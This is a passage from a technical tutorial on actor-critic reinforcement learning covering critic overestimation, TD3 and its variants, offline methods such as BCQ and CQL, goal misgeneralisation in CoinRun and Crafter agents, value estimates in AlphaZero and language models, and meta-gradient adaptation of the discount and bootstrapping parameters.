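Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate to earlier states. Suppose every state offers three actions that earn no reward and lead to the same next state, and each estimate misses its target by a new random error, equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the last state, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.75. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, it averages 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.425. In a long episode, the average approaches 7.5 at the early states, although their true value is 0.

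Thrun and Schwartz studied tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Discounting makes the correct values fall slightly with each step away from the goal, and the agent reaches the goal by moving toward higher values. If overestimation adds more at each step than discounting removes, the order reverses and the agent may move away from the goal. In one of the bad cases they analysed, an agent with five actions and a path of 60 steps needed errors below about 0.0094 to learn the best route.

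In a test of the analysis, a simulated robot had to get around an obstacle. The method that worked best failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98. With one of the less successful neural networks, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, even though no true value could be higher than 1.

### A second critic to check the first

The overestimate arises because the same errors determine both which action looks best and how good it looks. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates choosing the action from valuing it by training two critics on different experience. It uses one critic to pick the best-looking action in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value for the target, and it swaps their roles at random.

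In the three-action example, the second critic's error for the chosen action is still +1 or −1 with equal chance, however the first critic selected that action. The second critic's estimate therefore averages 0, the correct value.

Van Hasselt demonstrated the difference with roulette. The agent could make any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22, or about $9.60 with a different schedule of step sizes. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much faster.

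When actions differ in value, the second critic's estimate can be too low. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another 1, with the same errors of ±1. The first critic picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so the second critic's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.75, while a single critic's highest estimate averages 1.25. The best action is worth 1, so 0.75 is an underestimate for Q-learning, which is meant to estimate that action's value. But an agent that follows the first critic will earn 0.75 on average, so the estimate is correct for a critic meant to estimate the current policy's value.

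Neural-network versions of double Q-learning made the two value estimates less independent. Double DQN, the most widely used version, trains a single network and uses an older copy of it for the second estimate. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared Double DQN with two methods that train two critics, using 57 Atari games. Double DQN overestimated the most. Two critics that shared all but their last layer usually overestimated a little less, and two fully separate networks mostly underestimated. Both two-critic methods also scored better than Double DQN overall.

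### When the actor climbs the estimate

An actor-critic algorithm such as DDPG only makes small changes to the actor's output and never computes a maximum over actions, so it is less obvious that the critic will overestimate values.

In the first section's example, the critic's estimate was Q = 2 − (a − 0.7)² and the actor output 0.3. Suppose the episode ends after this action and the action's true value is 2 − (a − 0.3)². The critic's estimate is then too low for actions below 0.5 and too high for actions above it, and its errors average zero over the range from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.3, the estimate is 1.84 and the true value is 2. As the actor moves toward 0.7, the estimate rises to 2 and the true value falls to 1.84. The actor has moved from an action the critic underestimates to one it overestimates, even though the critic has not changed.

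Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version of this. They compare two small updates to the same policy. One follows the slope of the critic's estimate Q̂ and leads to the policy π₁. The other follows the slope of the true value Q, which no learner knows, and leads to π₂. Since each update is the best small step by its own measure, π₁ has the higher estimate and π₂ the higher true value. If Q̂ does not underrate π₂ on average, then

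Q̂(π₁) ≥ Q̂(π₂) ≥ Q(π₂) ≥ Q(π₁)

where each term is an average over states. The critic's estimate for the policy the actor actually reaches is therefore at least as high as that policy's true value. The middle step depends on the critic not already being too pessimistic, so the proof does not show that every actor-critic system overestimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues also measured how much the critic overestimates. They trained DDPG on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, and averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. They compared this average with an approximation of the true value, which they got by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the discounted returns. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated on both robots.

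Adapting Double DQN to this setting barely helped because the actor changes slowly and the older copy of the critic is too similar to the current one. Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics did better but did not remove the overestimation.

### TD3's three remedies

TD3, the algorithm that came out of this work, changes DDPG in three ways.

1. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the learning target.
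2. It updates the actor only once for every two updates of the critics, so the critics have more time to correct themselves before the actor responds.
3. It adds a little random noise to the next action when it computes the target. The critic then learns the average value of a small neighbourhood of actions, which flattens narrow peaks that the actor might otherwise climb.

In the three-action example, the first critic's highest estimate is +1 seven times out of eight. The lower of the two critics' estimates for that action is then the second critic's, which averages 0. In the remaining case, the first critic's highest estimate is −1, so the lower of the two is also −1. The overall average is −0.125, a slight underestimate.

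Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because overestimates spread more. The actor moves toward actions the critic overrates, and their inflated values then enter the critic's later targets. Underrated actions mostly don't affect those targets, because the actor moves away from them.

They also removed the remedies one at a time. The table gives average returns at the end of training for four simulated robots. All the versions use the same network design and settings.

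| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three remedies (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower of two estimates | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| None of the three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Taking the lower estimate mattered most on three of the robots. Without it, the return on Ant fell by about four fifths, but HalfCheetah did slightly better, so how much harm overestimation does depends on the task.

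### Can a critic be too pessimistic?

Later researchers objected that TD3 replaces one bias with another. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, modelled the two critics' errors as bell curves with about the same mean m. The average error of the lower estimate is then

m − √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / √(2π)

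where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors and ρ is the correlation between them. If both critics overestimate by 0.3 on average, both standard deviations are 1 and the errors are independent, the lower estimate is too low by about 0.26. Noisier critics make the underestimate larger.

Saglam and colleagues compared TD3's estimates with actual returns and found that its critics overestimated early in training and underestimated later. On Ant, the gap kept growing. They accept that underestimation is less harmful than overestimation, but point out that the actor may avoid a good action for a long time if the critics underrate it. An agent that rarely takes an action also collects little experience that could correct the estimate, so an underestimate can persist even if it doesn't spread.

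They responded by adding a third critic. The target is the lower of the third critic's estimate and the higher of the first two estimates. In the three-action example, this reduces the underestimate from 0.125 to 0.0625.

Sinigaglia, Turcato and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, object that taking a minimum offers no way to adjust the amount of pessimism. They instead use one critic and train it with an objective that penalizes estimates above the target more than estimates below it. If the targets for some action are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an ordinary critic learns 0.5. If squared errors above the target count double, it learns 1/3. Developers can adjust the pessimism by changing this ratio, and a single critic needs less memory and computing time. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*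 (2025) surveys other proposals, including a learned positive correction and targets that mix the higher and lower estimates.

None of these has replaced the use of several critics. *VaDar* (2026) still describes a group of critics as the standard remedy for overestimation and uses ten by default.

Recent measurements suggest that no single level of pessimism suits all tasks. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026), a single critic predicts the mean and standard deviation σ of its learning target. The algorithm subtracts βσ from the predicted mean, so a larger β means more pessimism. Özalp trained agents with five values of β and compared the critic's predictions with the discounted returns the agents earned. The table gives final scores for four of the nine tasks.

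| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| Lunar Lander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| Swimmer | 104 | 94 | 70 | 54 | 46 |

On Hopper, scores were low when the critic overestimated, and they improved as β increased. On Lunar Lander and Swimmer, scores were highest with no pessimism and fell as the critic began to underestimate. Özalp knows of no way to choose β except by trying several values, and calls this the method's main bottleneck.

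On eight of the nine tasks, Özalp's method also beat a version that used the lower of two estimates. But Özalp picked β separately for each task using the results, which favours the method.

Another argument against penalising disagreement between critics is that it discourages actions the agent has rarely tried, which are the ones critics disagree about most. Özalp argues that the agent should try these actions to learn about them. Such pessimism reduces exploitation of the critic's errors partly by keeping the agent away from the experience that would correct them.

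Less overestimation does not guarantee better behaviour either. Nagarajan and colleagues say that their results do not show a causal link between the two. In one of their Atari runs, the estimates diverged downward.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

When an agent learns online, the actor's exploitation of the critic's errors tends to be self-limiting. If the actor shifts to an overrated action, the agent takes it, earns less than the critic predicted, and the estimate falls. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset, such as records of a factory robot or of past medical treatment, can't test an overrated action this way, so if the dataset doesn't contain that action, the estimate isn't corrected.

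In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained one DDPG agent in the usual way and another only on the experience the first collected. In one experiment, both agents learned simultaneously from the same stored experience, but only the first acted in the environment. The second performed much worse. In another, all the data came from a policy that was already good. The second agent soon preferred actions that the good policy never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

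Data from a skilled policy can make the problem worse. Such a policy takes few bad actions, so the data contain little evidence that those actions are bad, and the critic has to extrapolate their values from the actions it was trained on. The actor then selects the actions with the most optimistic estimates.

Their solution, BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), limits the actions the agent can consider. A separate network learns to generate actions similar to those in the data. For a given state, the algorithm generates several of these actions, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one the critic rates highest. The critic's errors about actions very different from those in the data no longer matter, because the agent never considers those actions. In these experiments, BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data.

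Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows every action but changes the critic's estimates. It adds a penalty to the critic's training objective:

α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_data) ]

Here a_data is the action in the dataset, and α sets the strength of the penalty (earlier, α was the step size). The highest estimates dominate the first term, so reducing it lowers the estimates for the actions that look best. The second term raises the estimate for the action in the dataset.

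Suppose three actions have estimates of 0, 0 and 2, and the dataset contains only the first. With α = 1, the penalty pushes the first estimate up with a strength of 0.89 and pushes the second and third down with strengths of 0.11 and 0.79. These pushes sum to zero, so the overall level of the estimates stays about the same while the third action loses its lead. The ordinary training objective still applies, so an action with good results in the data can keep a high estimate.

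Kumar and colleagues prove that if the penalty weight α is large enough, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is not too high on average. However, the penalty lowers the estimates for excellent actions that are missing from the data as well as for overrated ones. The objection that pessimism prevents useful exploration matters less here, because an agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot explore.

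### Actors that only reweight what they tried

The actor has less opportunity to exploit the critic's errors in PPO than in DDPG, because PPO's actor never follows the gradient of the critic's estimate and learns only from actions the agent has taken. An error about the value of an untried action therefore cannot directly move the actor toward that action.

The critic's errors also have less effect in PPO, because they are multiplied by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, overrating the next state by 1 adds only 0.05 to the advantage.

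The critic in PPO estimates the value of states that the current policy has just visited. If the actor starts visiting an overrated state more often, the returns from that state enter the critic's next training batch. DDPG and TD3 train mostly on a large store of older experience, and their targets include the estimated value of the action the current actor would take in the next state. The agent may never have taken that action there.

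PPO's limit on policy changes may help too. Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021), in *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*, derived an upper bound on the critic's error that depends on how much the policy has changed. A critic that was accurate for the old policy needs little correction if the new one is similar. If the policy changes a lot, both the data and the correct values change, and the bound is higher. Their algorithm penalizes the difference between consecutive policies, and they note that other ways of keeping policies close could work. PPO's clipping has a similar purpose, so it probably helps in the same way, though their analysis concerns critics that estimate Q(s,a) from stored experience.

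PPO actors can still exploit a critic. The language model in the previous section whose answers became much shorter was probably moving toward text that its critic overrated. But training could reinforce that text only after the model had produced it. Setting λ = 1 would have removed the incentive to favor overrated text.

### Estimated value against measured return

Engineers usually detect exploitation by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the policy earns. They pause training, run the policy for many episodes, and record the critic's estimate at each step and the discounted return from that step onward. An accurate estimate would equal that return on average. If the estimates keep rising through training while the returns level off or fall, the actor is probably exploiting the critic.

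Rising value estimates alone don't show that the actor is exploiting the critic's errors, since estimates also rise when learning succeeds. A gap between estimates and returns isn't enough evidence either, because a constant gap may be harmless if the error is the same for every action. Averaging the gap across states can also hide exploitation if the critic overrates some states and underrates others.

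Comparing the critic's estimate with the actor's actual return is informative only if both measure the same thing. Estimates of discounted return will look far too low next to an undiscounted score. In SAC, the critic's estimate includes a bonus for random behaviour, so comparing it with rewards alone can show a gap even when the critic is right.

To find the cause of the gap, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on Hopper with and without a learning actor. They also varied how quickly the copy of the critic that supplies the targets was updated to match the current critic. With a fixed policy, the estimates converged to similar values at every speed. When the actor learned from the critic, the estimates diverged if the copy changed quickly. The critic's training was unstable in both cases, but this instability made the estimates diverge only when combined with an actor that learned from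 them.

Some overestimates can be detected without measuring the policy's actual return. If the reward never exceeds R at any step and γ is less than 1, no return can exceed R/(1 − γ), so a higher estimate must be wrong. Thrun and Schwartz's robot could earn at most 1, so a value of 11 was impossible. This check matters most with a fixed dataset, where running the policy may be too dangerous or expensive. It finds only extreme cases, since a policy can be much worse than the critic predicts even when every estimate is within the possible range.

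### Two critics with the same errors

Critic exploitation is one form of the pressure a judge must withstand to pass test 4. Ruth's craving changes her judgement directly, but in the example with the actor at 0.3, the critic's estimates stayed the same and the actor moved to where they were wrong. A critic can therefore be accurate for nearly all actions and still rate a bad habit highly, because training moves the actor toward the few actions it gets wrong.

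The second critic in TD3 is a weaker safeguard than it would be if its errors were independent of the first one's. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that both critics learn from the same batches of experience, toward the same target, which uses the same next action. The two networks differ in little besides their random initial parameters. If the shared experience contains no evidence that an action is bad, both critics may overrate it.

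Suppose the second critic in the three-action example copies the first one's error half the time and has an independent error otherwise. Its estimate of the chosen action then averages 0.375 instead of 0, and the lower of the two estimates averages about +0.31 instead of −0.125. The lower estimate is too high on average once the critics share more than one error in seven. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula of Saglam and colleagues similarly implies that the minimum of the two critics that each overestimated by 0.3 would still be about 0.12 too high.

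Averaging many critics removes most of the random noise in their estimates but none of the bias they share. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) divides the error of a group of critics into a systematic bias and random noise that averages to zero, and the theory in *CARE-VI* (2026) assumes a similar division. Disagreement among critics doesn't reveal the shared bias either, because critics that are wrong in the same way agree with each other.

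Engineers could give each critic its own data, as van Hasselt's original method did. Nagarajan and colleagues tried this on 11 Atari games, using each piece of experience to train only one critic. When the critics shared most of their layers, overestimation fell in every game and the scores were mostly similar. When the critics were separate networks, and therefore more independent, the scores were clearly worse in ten of the 11 games. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the separate networks drifted too far apart, since each one's learning target depends on the other.

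An unprotected DDPG critic does badly on test 4 in tasks such as Hopper, where it estimated the actor's return to be well above what the actor earned. TD3's critics are harder to exploit, mainly because the algorithm uses the lower of their two estimates. Neither critic can detect which action is overrated. When both overrate the same action, only the rewards that follow it can correct them, and an agent trained on a fixed dataset never receives those rewards.

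## Do the critic's values match what the agent pursues?

If a critic's estimates were the agent's own assessment of what is worth doing, they should agree with what the agent does. Training keeps them in rough agreement by making the actor more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value and by using the resulting rewards to correct the estimates. Nothing maintains this agreement once training stops or the agent meets a situation unlike any it trained on.

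### Values as a critic's output

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that human preferences are largely the output of a critic. They start from animal experiments, in which a hungry mouse's dopamine neurons come to respond to a red light that always comes on three seconds before a food pellet, and stop responding to the pellet itself. Similarly, the TD error moves to earlier steps when a reward becomes predictable. They extend this to everything people care about. In their view, if someone values freedom, her brain's representation of freedom has acquired a high learned value, as the light has for the mouse, and she favours plans that she expects to lead to freedom.

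The evidence for the extension is limited. Brain scans show similar activity when people receive money and when they receive social approval. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a drink of water, even when the information can't change how much they get. Both findings fit the proposal, but neither involves anything as abstract as freedom.

The idea is attractive for AI safety because a critic has a single output that anyone can read, whereas a large network's goals are hard to find among its parameters. Developers could describe an outcome to a system and see how highly its critic rates it. They could also edit the critic, for example by having the system represent human flourishing and strengthening the connections from that representation to the critic's output. Supporters expect the edited critic to favour plans that lead to human flourishing and, over time, to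 train habits that serve it. They accept that someone would still have to decide what the system should value, and that its values might shift later.

The effect of editing the critic depends on the algorithm. In PPO with λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, an edit would leave the actor's expected update the same, whereas in DDPG it would change the actor's update. Further training on the same reward would gradually undo the edit unless the developers also froze the critic.

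### The heroin objection

One objection to the proposal uses the example of heroin. Heroin would produce a very strong reward signal in almost anyone who took it, but a person can know this and still not want it. If her preferences were whatever her critic would rate highly, she would prefer heroin. According to the objection, her aversion is stored in her actor, the inclinations that her critic helped train over her life. These inclinations lead her to avoid something her critic would rate highly if she tried it. Examining only her reward circuitry would therefore not reveal that she avoids the drug.

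Supporters answer that her critic already lowers her estimate of heroin's value, because when she considers taking it, she also imagines withdrawal and losing her job, and the critic assigns low values to those outcomes. They grant that habits can run without the critic, but hold that deliberate choices use it.

The two sides partly mean different things by "critic". Heroin strongly affects what Barto called the fixed critic, whatever the person has learned. The adaptive critic's prediction depends on its experience and on how much it discounts future rewards. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 5 at once and −1 at every later step. The exact value of taking it is 5 − γ/(1 − γ), which is +4 with a discount factor of 0.5 and −4 with a discount factor of 0.9. An adaptive critic with a high enough discount factor can therefore assign heroin as low a value as the person does. The objection does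 succeed against anyone who infers the person's values from the reward signal alone.

It also leaves a problem for the adaptive critic. Someone who walks past a dealer out of habit uses no estimate, so if her actor and critic disagreed, her behaviour would follow the actor. Experiments on artificial agents can test whether learned actors and critics disagree in this way.

### The coin and the wall

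In the best-known test, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

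When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing something that had coincided with the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

They next tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Discounting explains little of the rise, since the discount factor was 0.999 and a reward of 10 that is 35 steps away is still worth 9.66. The estimates probably rose because an agent near the end has fewer chances left to die. It makes sense for a critic to learn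 this, but one that had also learned what earns the reward would have given lower estimates when the coin was missing.

Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are weaker evidence than the averages because it was often hard to tell whether an object raised or lowered the estimate. Deadly buzzsaws, for example, sometimes appeared to raise it. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the coin may have mattered somewhat.

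In their last experiment, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay during training. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had been seeking the states its critic rated highest, it would have stopped near the wall or come back after overshooting. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

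### How one reward can teach two lessons

This can happen even when nothing goes wrong in training. For example, an agent in a short corridor can stand at positions 1 to 4. Position 4 is next to the end wall, and moving right from there collects a coin worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct values for an agent that always moves right are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10.

The critic can fit these values perfectly with the rule 10 × 0.9ᵈ, where d is the distance from the spot beside the wall. The actor can do equally well with the rule "always move right". If someone removes the coin and opens the wall, so that the corridor continues to positions 5 and 6, the critic's rule gives them 9 and 8.1. Position 4 still has the highest estimate, but the actor keeps moving right. The two rules never conflicted during training, so no update could have made them agree.

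As in the assembly-line example, the actor and critic need different information, because the critic's output has to change along the corridor while the actor's can stay the same. Garcin and colleagues also measured how much information an agent's features carry about whether two observations were consecutive. With separate networks, the critic's features carried 324% more of this information than shared features did, and the actor's carried 96% less. An actor that always moves right needs little information about how far along the level it is.

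In the CoinRun agents, however, the actor and critic were small output networks on top of one large shared network that processed the image. They generalised differently even though they shared most of their parameters.

PPO uses the critic only during training, so the critic's high estimate at the wall could not change the actor's tendency afterward, as test 3 requires. Had training continued in the opened corridor, the step from position 4 to position 5 would have given a TD error of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, making a move to the right less likely at position 4. Until the lack of reward lowered the critic's estimates too, training would have pushed the actor toward waiting beside a wall that no longer had a coin.

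### Follow-up work on the actor

Langosco and colleagues compared the actor and critic in only one game, with small networks. Their other experiments, with mazes, keys and chests, examined the agent's behaviour. Later researchers have also mostly studied the actor. *CoinRun* (2023) tested agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in new places. The standard agent collected the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline. An agent that formed two hypotheses about the true reward and let a person choose between them beat the baseline by 16.20 percentage points.

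*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can come close to the highest average return in training and still pursue the wrong goal, if levels that distinguish it from the right goal are rare. In the paper's grid-world experiments, repeatedly choosing levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return helped prevent this. The results support the claim that an actor can learn the wrong goal, but they don't show how often its critic learns a different goal from the actor's.

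In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), PPO agents in CoinRun could ask a supervisor for help. Help improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after mistakes had already happened. This is discouraging for the hope that signals inside an agent will give early warning of a wrong goal.

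### Reading a critic in Crafter

The interpretability study *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines in more detail what a critic's estimates mean, using a newer agent. The researchers trained the agent with PPO on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or mining a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. The researchers changed one part of a game state at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

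Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 states, the critic gave a higher estimate to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe than to any version that lacked one or both. It had therefore learned more than an association between diamonds and reward. In 99.3% of another set of states, it rated a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one.

These comparisons suggest that a critic can be readable, but its output is not a list of things the agent wants. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states from the same episode. In 89.1% of episodes, the critic's estimate was lower in both states with the late inventory, usually the fuller one, than with the early one. Yet the agent made a stone pickaxe in practically every episode, so it would be wrong to read the lower estimate as a dislike of pickaxes. Making one gives an immediate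 reward of 1 and leaves one fewer reward to collect, so the value of the next state can fall even though the action was worthwhile. For example, if the estimate falls from 5 to 4.5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the TD error is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 − 5 = +0.455, and training makes the action more likely.

The Crafter agent also ended 69.0% of episodes by walking into lava, which looks self-destructive. Just before it did so, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of cases, and food, water or energy was almost always nearly exhausted. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward or penalty, so the TD error for the step is −V(s). When the estimate is negative, this error is positive and reinforces the step. Naderi and colleagues compare the agent's condition to depression, but the TD error explains the behaviour without that comparison. When they trained another agent with a penalty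 of 2 for dying, it did not end episodes this way, and it did better on the two hardest achievements.

In most of these cases the critic's estimates agree with what the actor does, unlike at the permeable wall. One likely reason is that Naderi and colleagues tested their agent in the kind of world it had trained in, whereas the CoinRun agent had never seen an open wall. They studied only one game, with one training run for each version of the reward.

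### Critics and value signals in language models

In language models, a critic can be a poor guide to what helps the actor, even on the tasks used for training. *VinePPO* (2024) sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the PPO critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest true value. The critic did little better than chance for most of training. *TPPO* (2026) tested something simpler, whether the critic's estimate rises and falls with the chance of eventual success. The estimate moved in the right direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.91% at the last.

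The actor can still improve with such a critic if its advantages depend mostly on the observed return. But a developer who tried to infer the model's values from the critic's estimates would learn little about which reasoning steps the model has come to favour. GRPO doesn't train a critic, so it provides no such estimates.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models contain a small set of "value neurons", whose activity predicts the expected value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts the TD error at each reasoning step. Controlled interventions supported the claim that the value neurons have a specific role, and the dopamine neurons were useful for guiding a search over reasoning steps. If the finding holds up, the network that generates a language model's text may also contain something like a critic. However, a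 neuron's activity can predict that an answer will be correct without making the model favour correct answers. To show that the prediction influences the model's choices, researchers would need to change the neuron's activity and see the choices change to match.

### Agents that consult a value estimate

Some systems do use a value estimate to choose actions. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) use a thought experiment to compare AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo) with an actor-critic agent. Replacing a trained actor-critic agent's value network with a random function would not affect its play. Doing the same to AlphaZero would make its moves almost random, whereas making its policy uniform would only weaken its play somewhat.

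AlphaZero has one network with two outputs, a policy and a value, and it uses both to search through possible continuations. At each position in the search, it explores the move with the highest

Q + c p √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value estimate of the positions explored after the move, p is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy likes and the search has rarely tried. At the end, the program normally plays the move it has explored most.

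Suppose the policy gives a quiet move a probability of 0.9 and a sacrifice 0.1, and the value estimates after the two moves are 0.1 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Let c be 1, and let Q be 0 for a move the search hasn't tried. The search explores the quiet move 12 times before it first tries the sacrifice. The sacrifice's high value estimate then keeps the search exploring it, and after 25 visits the sacrifice leads 13 to 12. If the budget had been 20 visits, the program would still have played the quiet move.

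*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports conflicts of this kind in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. The paper collects 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final policy picks another. The winning move is often a sacrifice, and the policy usually picks a quieter one. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output is higher after the winning move than after the policy's choice. Given enough search, the engine finds the winning move.

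The policy chooses a move from the current position, while the value estimates are for positions one move later, where the point of a sacrifice may be easier to recognise. The two outputs therefore do not quite contradict each other about the same position. Search produces the later positions and compares them, which neither output does alone.

AlphaZero's training doesn't require its policy and value predictions to agree either. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) notes that the training objective rewards the accuracy of each separately, and reports that the two often contradict each other. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found such contradictions in games as simple as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four by comparing the program's usual move probabilities with those it would get by looking one move ahead and using only the value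 estimates. One remedy is to switch at random between these two ways of choosing moves during training, which pushes them toward agreement.

During search, the value estimate can overrule the move the policy initially favours, which is the role that supporters of the critic proposal give it in deliberate choices. But during play, this changes only the move chosen. If the same position comes up again, the policy will still favour the quiet move and the search will have to overrule it again, much as Ruth has to give her cigarettes to the neighbour every evening. The policy changes only in training, when it learns to match the proportion of visits that the search gave to each move.

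## How do meta-gradient methods adapt the learning target?

In the methods covered so far, training changes the policy and the critic's estimates but not the formula for the learning target. Engineers choose the discount factor γ and the bootstrapping parameter λ in advance, or fix a rule for setting them, as VAPO does for λ. The best values vary between tasks and can change as an agent improves. Early in training, an agent often learns faster with a low discount factor, but keeping it low later makes the agent give too little weight to distant rewards.

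Meta-gradient methods adjust such quantities during training. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the form of the return itself, within the training run of a single agent. They treat γ and λ as meta-parameters, and the algorithm changes them according to how well the agent does after each update. (The next section covers methods that learn a reward function, or a learning rule shared by many agents.)

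### Learning from one stretch of experience, testing on the next

Let θ stand for the parameters of the actor and critic together, and η for the meta-parameters. An ordinary update uses a stretch of experience τ to turn θ into new parameters θ′:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

The function f is the usual actor-critic update, which depends on η because γ and λ determine the target. The method then adds a test and a second update.

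1. The algorithm updates θ to θ′ using the current η.
2. It measures how well θ′ does on the next stretch of experience, τ′. The measure is the meta-objective J′, which uses fixed reference values η′, such as γ′ and λ′.
3. It computes how a small change in η would have changed the result.
4. It changes η slightly in the direction that would have improved the result.

Step 3 is possible because the update is a smooth function of γ and λ, so the chain rule applies:

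∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη)

The first factor measures how the new parameters affect the result, and the second measures how the meta-parameters affect the new parameters. If J′ is an error, step 4 is η ← η − β ∂J′/∂η, where β is now the step size for the meta-parameters. The algorithm tests on new experience because a target that fits the noise in τ will probably do badly on τ′. This needs no extra data, since the algorithm can use each of the two stretches to test an update made on the other.

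The second factor is harder to compute than it looks. The old parameters θ came from earlier updates, which also depended on η, so

dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ) dθ/dη + ∂f/∂η

The last term is the direct effect of η on the latest update. The rest carries forward its effect on all the earlier ones. But ∂f/∂θ has an entry for every pair of parameters, which comes to a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Xu and colleagues replace the whole expression with a running total z, which they update by

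z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η

where μ is between 0 and 1. In their large experiments they set μ to 0, so the algorithm considered only the effect of η on the latest update.

The target is the λ-return, which mixes the critic's estimate for the next state with the return observed from there:

g = r + γ[(1 − λ)V(s′) + λg′]

Here g′ is the λ-return from the next state. The critic moves V(s) toward g, and the actor uses g − V(s) as its advantage, so a change in γ or λ affects both. As in generalised advantage estimation, a lower λ reduces noise but increases bias from the critic.

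### A worked step

Suppose the critic's estimate for a state is 0, the reward is 1 and the estimate for the next state is 2. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0, the target is

g = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is 1. The agent then revisits the state and gets the same reward and next state. The reference discount factor γ′ is 1, so the reference return is 1 + 2 = 3 and the squared error of the new estimate is (3 − 1)² = 4.

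Raising γ by a small amount raises the target by twice that amount, because the next state's estimate is 2. The learning rate halves the effect, so the new estimate rises by the same amount as γ. The derivative of the squared error with respect to γ is therefore

−2 × (3 − 1) × 1 = −4

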